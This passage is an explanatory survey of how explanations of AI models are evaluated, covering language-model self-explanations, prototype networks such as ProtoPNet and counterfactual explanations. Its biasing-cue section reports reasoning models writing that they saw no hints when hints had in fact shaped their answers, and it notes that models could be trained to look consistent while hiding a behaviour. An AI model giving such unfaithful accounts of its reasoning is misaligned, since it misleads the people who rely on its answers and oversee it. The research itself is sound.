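Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, which is how good people rated an explanation to be. The correlation between the two was 0.012, while the correlation between different raters' scores was 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make them more precise.

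There are two problems with reading precision as faithfulness. First, it has no baseline. Even without an explanation, an observer could often guess that a model will answer that sparrows can fly, so 80% precision may include many easy cases. Second, a mismatch can come from a difference in background knowledge. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model then answers that pigs can't, it may be applying that rule while treating pigs as herbivores. Chen and colleagues had observers fill such gaps with human knowledge, because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long. This makes sense if the purpose is to help people, but some of the errors then don't come from the explanation.

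### Biasing cues

An experimenter can also introduce a reason for an answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Parcalabescu and Frank describe such a test by Turpin and colleagues (2023). For example, a model might correctly answer that 3! is 6, not 3. The experimenter then adds a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the answer is 3. If the model then reasons that 3! = 3 and gives that answer without mentioning the suggestion, its explanation counts as unfaithful. Other versions use example questions whose correct answer is always option A, or details that invite a stereotyped answer.

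The answer changed when the experimenter added the cue, so the cue is part of the reason for the answer. The test shows this without a general theory of how the model works, but it reveals only a small part of the ground truth. An explanation that mentions the cue may still be wrong about everything else.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that later work extended these findings to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Sometimes the model wrote that it saw no hints, although the hints had influenced its answer.

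It is less clear what an omission proves. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that we shouldn't expect a model to mention a cue it doesn't recognise. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This claim is easier to accept if faithfulness is a matter of degree, since every usable explanation leaves something out. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on an answer would usually want to know that the model gave it because of a suggestion in the prompt.

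A more practical problem is that the test only works on models that follow the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models do this less often as they improve, which leaves the test with less to measure. They quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card that it did not "currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

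### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nearly all such tests measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and don't look at what happens inside it. A model could use separate parts of its network to answer and to explain, and its answers and explanations could still agree. Developers could even train a model to look consistent while it hides a behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

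The tests also disagree with one another, which one would not expect if they all measured faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 models. On e-SNLI, the share of LLaMA 2-7b's explanations counted as faithful ranged from 1% with the biasing-cue test to 65% with a test that inserts extra words into the input. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored either 0% or 100% on every chain-of-thought test on that dataset. It hardly reacted to changes in its input, so it passed the tests that require a stable answer and failed those that require the answer to change.

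Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares each input token's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. It estimates these contributions by removing tokens in many combinations, a more elaborate version of the subtraction used in feature attribution. A score of 1 means the two patterns match, and −1 means they are opposite. For post-hoc explanations on e-SNLI, the Mistral 7B model scored −0.08 in its basic version and 0.18 in its chat version. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP is closer to the model's inner workings but still measures self-consistency.

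The objection is right about claims about how a model works internally. It matters less to a doctor who wants to know whether a model would give the same diagnosis to a slightly older patient. Her question is about the model's output, so a consistency test on relevant inputs gives her direct evidence.

Some consistency tests are weak even by this standard. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses one that edits an explanation until it supports a different answer, then gives the model the original question with the edited text. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test also has the label leakage problem, because a model that copied the conclusion of any text in its prompt would always pass.

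*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that randomness can lead a model to give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, so a single run is poor evidence of whether an explanation is faithful.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A self-explanation is easier to check if it makes a definite claim about the model's behaviour. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. For example, a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135 might claim that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. The researchers then gave the model the altered case in a new session.

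The researchers used three small datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. They could therefore obtain the model's prediction for every possible input and find the nearest input with a different prediction. This allowed them to report two measures for each model. The flip rate is the share of suggested changes that altered the prediction. The excess distance is how much further a suggested change went than it needed to, on a scale where 1 would span the whole dataset.

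When the researchers asked only for a change, most suggestions worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 had a flip rate of 100% on all three datasets, with average excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it used the largest available values for every feature in 46% of cases. The prediction would change for a 10,000-square-foot house with four floors, but a reader learns almost nothing from this example about the values at which the prediction starts to change.

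When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change, the suggestions usually didn't change the prediction. The average flip rate on the income dataset fell from 97% to 36%. Across all seven models and three datasets, the models found the smallest change only 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Suggestions that don't change the prediction are the more harmful errors, because the user is told that a small change makes a difference when it doesn't.

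The failures don't seem to come from arithmetic or randomness. When o3 had to pick the closest of four alternatives, it was right every time. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed suggestions on the income dataset still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original task. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 70B and found none in which the model explicitly tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. One explanation they offer is that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another session. Among the 2024 and 2025 models they tested, the more capable ones did no better.

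### Evidence that self-explanations help

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues (2026), who measured whether these explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour on similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The two questions in a pair usually describe real cases that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain, which keeps the inputs realistic and makes background knowledge less important. Five other language models acted as observers. They were given both questions and the model's answer to the first, and predicted its answer to the second with and without the explanation.

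This supplies the baseline that precision lacks. The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy in predicting a model's answers from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 30%. The 18 models had NSG scores from 11.0% to 36.5%, with accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the gap between these scores and 100%. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the actual score of 35.6%.

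An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the case. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Explained models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
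| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those written by a different model, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so most of it doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, again killing the four men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an NSG of 6.0%, and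 most on predicting diabetes, with 42.8%.

These results are compatible with models' failures to identify the smallest change to an input that would alter their answer. Learning that a model gives a lot of weight to age can help an observer guess its answer for an older patient, even if neither the observer nor the model can identify the age at which the answer changes.

How much explanations help also depends on the observer and the questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used StrategyQA and seven ways of generating related questions. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points when the observer was a weaker language model, but by only about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without them. The most informative questions for the weaker observer usually replaced a key term with a related one,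 while changing words like "all" to "some" was among the best methods for the stronger observer. In a small test with 28 people, explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

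## Prototype explanations

A language model can write an explanation that has little to do with how it computed its answer. One way to avoid this is to build the explanation into the computation, so that the model can't produce an output without it. Some prototype explanations do this by showing a typical case, or part of one, that the model compares with the input to produce its output. But "prototype" also refers to examples that play no part in the computation.

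Some prototypes only summarise a dataset. An algorithm picks a few real cases that together resemble most of the others. For example, it might reduce a clinic's flu records to one textbook case, one mild case and one without a fever. However well these cases represent the records, they explain a classifier trained on them only if it works by comparing new inputs with the selected cases.

One way to explain a trained classifier's output is to show the user the nearest training examples. A program records the network's activations for the new input and searches the training set for the images with the most similar activations. This works for almost any neural network, but the classifier's output doesn't depend on the search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *This Looks Like That* that prototypes researchers find by inspecting a trained network also take no part in its computation, so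 explanations based on them are not always faithful. The exception is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, where the examples do determine the output because the classifier chooses the most common label among the k closest ones.

ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), a method by Chen and colleagues, builds prototypes into a neural network. Each prototype represents a small part of a training image, such as a sparrow's head.

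### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a new photograph in four steps.

1. *Embedding.* A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector (a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers) and corresponds roughly to a patch of the image 32 pixels wide.
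2. *Comparison.* The model stores 10 prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length. For every prototype and every cell, the model computes the distance d between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
3. *Best match.* For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
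4. *Weighted sum.* The score for a species is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀s₂₀₀₀, where s is a prototype's best score and w is its weight for that species. A standard formula then turns the scores of all species into probabilities.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. In another example, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for a head prototype and 4.392 for a wing prototype of its species. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the score for red-bellied woodpecker.

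Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, so that every training image has a patch close to some prototype of its own species, and its patches stay far from the prototypes of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, which allows ProtoPNet to show the prototype as a picture. The third adjusts the weights and pushes those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

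To show where a prototype matches, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 score map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. The user then sees a "score sheet" with the matched patches, the prototypes and the points for each.

This design loses little accuracy. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared it with the same networks without prototypes. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate, and on two of the networks it was more accurate.

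### Do built-in prototypes need a faithfulness check?

Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification". According to *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), researchers consider the model inherently interpretable because the final layer is easy to analyse, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. One could argue from this that checking faithfulness is pointless, because the explanation is the model's reasoning.

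Part of this is true by construction. The final layer receives only the 2,000 similarity scores, so anyone can redo the sum and get exactly the model's output. LIME and language models' self-explanations don't guarantee this.

But the user sees only a few pairs of pictures, not all 2,000 scores. The pictures suggest that the model chose this species because this head looks like that head, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. The scores compare vectors, and the network that computes the vectors is as hard to understand as any other. The rectangle may also miss pixels that affected the score, because a cell's vector can depend on parts of the photograph far outside its own patch. The pictures may also cover only a small part of the sum. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) reports that most score sheets show three or four prototypes, which often contribute less than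 half of the final prediction.

Researchers have to check ProtoPNet's pictures because the pictures make its explanations understandable. One could treat the pictures as illustrations and count only the scores and weights as the explanation. That explanation would be perfectly faithful, but users would learn about as much from it as from a printout of the network's weights.

### Network similarity and human similarity

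In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They ran one experiment on each direction of this equivalence.

In one experiment, researchers looked for patches that the network matches to a prototype although people see no resemblance. They altered the pixels of correctly classified photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, to make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach. The network still named the right species, but its explanation now matched the head prototype to the stomach.

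They then measured how often this worked on 200 photographs per network, counting a success if any of the five best-matching prototypes moved to an arbitrary new place. The success rate was 99.5% for one network and 93.0% for another. Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

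This shows that the network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments of similarity, but only on photographs that somebody has tampered with. The other experiment is more worrying because the same problem could easily happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as if they had come from a different source. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice. When the researchers gave the trained networks an uncompressed photograph of one of those 100 species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the bird looked the same.

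Accuracy also fell, from 80–82% on a test set compressed like the training data to 45–50% on the original one. The two test sets differed for only half of the species, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 points. The networks had learned to recognise them largely by the compression, and the score sheet did not show this. When a classifier relies on snow, a heatmap can highlight the snow, but compression traces lie in the same pixels as the bird. A rectangle around the wing can therefore be in the right place and still mislead readers about what matched.

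Randomly compressing half of the images during training largely solved the problem, and accuracy was about the same on both test sets. But developers can only do this if they already suspect that the model is using compression as a cue.

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) replaces the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a relative of ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer, with absurd ones taken from photographs of cars. Three versions of the model classified 84.5%, 86.1% and 87.2% of the test birds correctly with bird prototypes, and 77.8%, 83.6% and 85.7% with car prototypes. For a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the model's strongest evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

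A headlight would convince nobody that something is an auklet, but most people would have found the match convincing if the picture had shown another bird's eye. Baniecki and Biecek warn that this confirmation bias can hide how little the pictures explain. They deliberately swapped the prototypes and readjusted the model, so their experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model's prototypes are wrong, but it does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean what they seem to. In a separate experiment on medical images, they found that someone who controls a model's training can also make its prototypes hide the real cause of a prediction.

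### Consistency, stability and compactness

Researchers have developed several scores specifically for prototypes. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced two of them in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*.

*Consistency* is the share of prototypes that land on the same part of the object in different images. The CUB photographs come with labelled points for parts such as the beak and the wings, so a program can look up what each prototype has matched. A prototype that matches beaks in some photographs and feet in others is inconsistent. (This is not the Co-12 property of the same name.)

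*Stability* is the share of prototypes that still match the same part of the object after the evaluator adds noise to the image. A prototype that moves from the head to the stomach, for example, would lower the score.

*Compactness* usually refers to both global size, the number of prototypes the whole model uses, and local size, the number involved in a single prediction.

None of these scores measures faithfulness. A prototype that always lands on the beak is perfectly consistent, even if it responds to compression artifacts there. A prototype that matches anything blue would be inconsistent, although "blue" may accurately describe what the model uses. The labels are also imprecise. Turbé and colleagues point out that CUB doesn't mark the outlines of the parts, so evaluators draw a box of fixed size around each labelled point.

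The scores also don't depend on building prototypes into the model during training. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) derives prototypes from ordinary trained classifiers. It reports consistency 3.8% to 9.4% higher than earlier part-prototype networks on four base networks, and stability 11% to 23.7% higher, also on four.

### QuanProto: 22 metrics and three architectures

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) presents QuanProto, an open-source library of 22 metrics, 13 of them new to this field. The paper organises the metrics by Co-12 properties and uses them to compare ProtoPNet with two successors.

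ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype, so it needs far fewer prototypes. PIP-Net also shares prototypes, but it treats each position in the cells' vectors as a prototype instead of storing prototypes as vectors. It trains the network so that two altered copies of the same patch activate the same prototype. It allows no negative weights, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class.

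The table gives some results for CUB and NICO, a dataset of animals in varied surroundings. Schlinge and colleagues count a prototype as active if its score is more than 10% of the highest score for that image.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (CUB) | 70.18% | 67.33% | 74.00% |
| Prototypes in the model (CUB) | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Active prototypes per image (CUB) | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
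| Active prototypes per image (NICO) | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| Negative weights per positive weight (CUB) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three. It was the most accurate on all four datasets, and its prototypes matched clearly separate places in an image. Its matches also moved least under noise and changes in brightness or colour.

Other metrics rank the models differently. On CUB, ProtoPool has the smallest global size and PIP-Net has the smallest local size, but on NICO, PIP-Net has by far the largest local size. ProtoPNet's prototypes overlap least with the background, presumably because backgrounds are easy for several species to share. Although PIP-Net's matches barely move when the image changes, the order of its prototypes sometimes changes more, because the top five have very similar scores. A user who sees only the first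 two or three might therefore see different prototypes for nearly identical photographs.

All three models did badly on object-part consistency, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. Schlinge and colleagues found that a prototype often seems to show one clear concept in a single photograph but corresponds to several concepts across the test set.

The metrics closest to faithfulness test whether the highlighted region contains the pixels that matter. The evaluators add noise everywhere except inside the rectangle and measure how much the prototype's similarity score changes:

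change = |s(original) − s(noisy)| / s(original)

If the score falls by 25%, from 4 to 3, pixels outside the rectangle must have contributed to the match. The researchers drew the rectangles by tracing the score back through the network to the pixels, a more elaborate method than Chen and colleagues used. Even so, the results were mixed, with the rectangles most accurate for PIP-Net and least accurate for ProtoPool. This test checks only the location of a match, so it would not have detected reliance on compression traces within the rectangle.

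Some of the study's conclusions rest on small differences. Chen and colleagues had suggested pruning prototypes that match the background. Schlinge and colleagues found that pruning lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB from 70.18% to 69.12%, and inferred that background prototypes contribute significantly to its decisions. But the drop was smaller than the standard deviations over four runs (1.32 and 1.81 points), and accuracy on NICO rose slightly. All three models also scored about 5 to 10 points below their published accuracy on CUB and on a dataset of cars. PIP-Net was limited to a 7 × 7 grid instead of its usual 28 × 28, which made the comparison more uniform but may have disadvantaged PIP-Net.

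### Combining general and prototype-specific scores

Turbé and colleagues evaluated their model, ProtoFM, with general tests of explanation quality as well as prototype-specific ones. ProtoFM puts a small prototype classifier on top of a vision foundation model (a large network trained on vast numbers of images for many tasks). The foundation model stays fixed, so only about 1.3 million weights need training.

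The general tests come from FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds whose parts are known exactly. They measure three Co-12 properties: correctness (faithfulness), completeness and contrastivity. Contrastivity here means how well the explanation picks out the parts that distinguish one class from another. The researchers also measured consistency and stability on the same birds, which avoids the problem of drawing boxes around points.

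| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Contrastivity | General average | Consistency | Stability | Local size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 6 |

PIP-Net clearly scores best on the metrics designed for prototypes. It is perfectly consistent and stable, and it needs only two prototypes per prediction. However, its contrastivity is zero, and Turbé and colleagues report that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features the model used to tell the classes apart.

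ProtoViT has the opposite problem. Its explanations identify the distinguishing parts well, but its prototypes have no stable meaning, and a prediction involves 504 of them on average. It can still score highly on the general tests because they use the combined contribution of all prototypes to each part of the bird. No user could take in 504 prototypes, and a high score for all of them together is weak evidence about the quality of the few that would fit on a score sheet.

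The general average also hides large differences. It is the mean of correctness, completeness, contrastivity, the model's accuracy and a fifth score on which every model got at least 0.99. Accuracy was at least 0.94 for all four models, so accuracy and the fifth score together add almost 0.4 to each model's average but barely distinguish the models. PIP-Net therefore reaches 0.64 with a contrastivity of zero. The average is also insensitive to what individual prototypes mean. Removing a part of ProtoFM's training that ties its prototypes to the foundation model's features lowered consistency from 0.65 to 0.37, but the general average only from 0.92 to 0.90.

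Different studies also use the same names for different measurements, so those numbers can't be compared across papers. PIP-Net's consistency is 1.00 here but low in QuanProto, which used real photographs and a different formula. Turbé and colleagues list a local size of 10 for ProtoPNet on CUB, presumably the number of prototypes assigned to each species, while Schlinge and colleagues count 1,348 active prototypes.

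To show users how much a score sheet leaves out, Turbé and colleagues propose printing one more number on it, the *score explained by composition*:

SEC = points from the prototypes shown / total points for the predicted class

If the four prototypes on the sheet contribute 6 of 15 points, SEC is 40%, and the user knows that most of the evidence is missing from the sheet. SEC takes little computation and uses the architecture's only guarantee, that the points add up to the class score.

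Turbé and colleagues also checked ProtoFM's prototypes by eye on CUB. For each prototype, they drew 50 random images in which it had contributed to the prediction, and measured the share that fell into the most common category. This share averaged 86%, and it reached 100% for 17 of the 77 prototypes. Some prototypes didn't represent bird parts. One mostly matched people in the photographs, and another matched text such as signatures, which may reveal a bias in the dataset. Such prototypes can't raise a consistency score based only on bird parts, even though a developer looking for spurious correlations would want to find them.

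## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that gets a different output from the model. For example, if a model rejects a loan application, the applicant might learn that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €10,000 higher. She may care more about what would have changed the decision than about which typical cases she resembles.

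Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their behaviour to get a better result. A counterfactual can help with all three without describing the model's internal workings. It can also be correct about the model even if it makes no sense as a claim about the world. If a model favours Capricorns for loans, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" can be a correct explanation of a rejection.

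### Closeness plus a penalty for the wrong output

To find a counterfactual for the input x, a program looks for

x* = the input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes the difference between f(x′), the model's output for the changed input, and y′, the output the person wants. The parameter λ sets the weight of this penalty. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the original input and the changed one. The program starts with a small λ and finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

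Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 0.3, and she needs 0.5. The table compares three candidates.

| Change | Distance | Score | Total if λ = 50 | Total if λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Income €10,000 higher | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Income €20,000 higher | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With λ = 50, the search would choose the smaller raise, which doesn't get her the loan. Increasing λ to 200 makes the penalty for missing the target large enough that the search chooses the larger raise.

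The search works like activation maximisation, but it looks for the lowest total instead of the highest activation. Because a search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

Distance needs a common scale for features such as income and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest

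d(x, x′) = the sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies. Suppose five applicants earn €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €50,000 and €90,000. The median is €40,000, the differences from it are €20,000, €10,000, €0, €10,000 and €50,000, and the median of those differences is €10,000. Raising someone's income by €10,000 therefore adds 1 to the distance. One very rich applicant hardly affects this figure, whereas she would inflate a standard deviation. Adding up absolute differences also tends to give counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

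The choice of distance measure can determine the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict students' first-year law school grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one white student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction average.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (original values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
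| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Every row uses the same network and the same student. Without scaling, the search penalizes a one-point change in grade average as much as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary much more. As a result, it moves the grade average to −1.6, which is impossible.

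For two black students in the same experiment, the counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. This is direct evidence that the network's output depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the output is independent of race. The final counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network produced their predictions, so a correct counterfactual can omit the feature that an auditor most needs to know about.

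### Adding realism

Nothing in the objective rules out a grade average of −1.6. The objective also treats features as independent, so it could add ten years of work experience to a record without making the person any older. Later methods therefore add a constraint:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ being realistic

Counterfactuals for images need to be constrained to possible images, because the nearest image that changes the output usually differs from the original too faintly to see, which makes it an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues thought that coming from a "possible world" was at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original, and they didn't think counterfactuals would be reliable for images until researchers could describe which images are possible.

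In practice, a generator replaces that description. According to *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), diffusion models have become the dominant choice. The paper's method builds on an earlier one called DiME.

1. The program adds random noise to the photograph, enough to hide detail but not the overall layout.
2. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise. It has learned from real photographs, so each step moves the image towards something that looks like one.
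3. From the still noisy image, the program estimates what the finished image would look like and gives this estimate to the explained classifier.
4. The program works out how to change the image to reduce a loss, shifts the noisy image in that direction, and returns to step 2 until no noise is left.

The loss is

L = λ₁ (classification loss) + λ₂ (perceptual difference from x) + λ₃ (pixel difference from x)

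The classification loss is high when the classifier gives the target class a low probability. The other two terms keep the result close to the original photograph. Together, the three terms serve the same purpose as Wachter and colleagues' objective, while step 2 makes the result realistic.

DiME can alter the whole image when changing "not smiling" to "smiling", leaving the viewer unsure which change mattered. Guo and colleagues therefore allow changes only where the classifier's output is most sensitive. For smiles, they start with the most sensitive 5% of pixels and recompute the region at every step.

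The same idea works for tables, except that a program can raise an income slightly but can't move "married" slightly towards "single". In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) therefore replace each category with a set of weights, such as 0.9 for married and 0.1 for single. The weights can change gradually, and the largest one at the end determines the category.

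The generator can add content of its own, as it can in synthesised images of what a unit responds to. If smiling people in its training photographs usually have narrowed eyes, it may narrow the eyes when it adds a smile, even if the classifier uses only the mouth. A viewer can't tell from the picture which of the two changes altered the prediction.

### Six scores and their conflicts

Most evaluations combine several of the following scores.

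- *Flip rate* is the share of counterfactuals that change the model's prediction as intended.
- *Proximity* is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and smaller is better.
- *Sparsity* is how few features change. For faces, researchers often use another classifier to count how many attributes, such as glasses or a beard, have changed.
- *Realism* is how likely the counterfactual is under a model of the real data. For images, researchers usually report Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).
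- *Diversity* is how much several counterfactuals for the same input differ from each other.
- *Oracle score* is the share of counterfactuals that a second, independently trained model classifies as the explained model does.

Counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the photographs they came from, so they get good FID scores against those photographs almost automatically. Guo and colleagues therefore also report a version of FID that splits the dataset in two and compares counterfactuals made from one half with real images from the other.

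Several of these goals conflict. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) points out that optimising sparsity often reduces closeness. Suppose an applicant needs four more points, and each unit of income or savings gives her one. Raising income by four units changes one feature and has a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of 4. Raising income and savings by two units each changes two features, but the distance is only √8, or about 2.8.

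Closeness also conflicts with realism. The nearest input with a different output lies just across the model's decision boundary, often in a region with few real cases, and reaching a region with more of them requires a larger change. The nearest input may also get a poor oracle score, because a second model's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Closeness conflicts with diversity too, because every counterfactual added to the closest one must be at least as far from the original input.

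A method has to resolve these conflicts, for instance by using a weighted sum of the criteria or by finding the closest counterfactual among those that are realistic enough. Laugel and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by explaining one prediction on each of two datasets. They selected counterfactuals by closeness alone, realism alone, a weighted sum of the two, closeness within a dense region, and realism within a limited distance. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered widely across the data. Laugel and colleagues report that researchers usually justify their choice of criteria at length but rarely explain why they combine them as they do. They also warn that a weighted sum can produce a compromise that satisfies none of its criteria properly, and that a user without technical training is unlikely to notice.

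### Can the scores recognise a good counterfactual?

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, generated counterfactuals with three methods and checked whether the scores agreed with what they could see in the images. The gradient method applies Wachter and colleagues' objective to pixels. The guided method adds a term that pulls the image towards typical members of the target class. The generative method, which Hvilshøj and colleagues had developed, uses one network both to classify images and to generate them. Because this method explained a different classifier than the other two methods did, the results are informative about the scores but can't establish which method is best.

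Two of the scores, IM1 and IM2, rely on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds images well if they resemble the ones it learned from.

IM1 = rebuilding error of the target-class autoencoder / rebuilding error of the original-class autoencoder

IM2 = difference between the target-class and all-class autoencoders' versions / size of the image's pixel values

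Lower values are better for both. For example, if someone turns a picture of a 7 into a convincing 9, the autoencoder trained on 9s should reconstruct the new picture with less error than the one trained on 7s.

On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to add or remove makeup. Distance in the table is the sum of the absolute pixel differences plus the Euclidean distance.

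| Score | Gradient method | Guided method | Generative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 96% | 81% | 99% |
| Distance (lower is better) | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle score | 83% | 33% | 90% |

The gradient method made by far the smallest changes, but its Fréchet distance was about twice that of the generative method. (Hvilshøj and colleagues computed it with a small network instead of Inception, so these values aren't comparable with other papers' FIDs.) IM1 and IM2 scores were similar across methods and slightly better for the gradient method, even though its changes looked unrealistic. The guided method made larger changes than the gradient method and had the worst Fréchet distance, so larger changes don't guarantee realism either.

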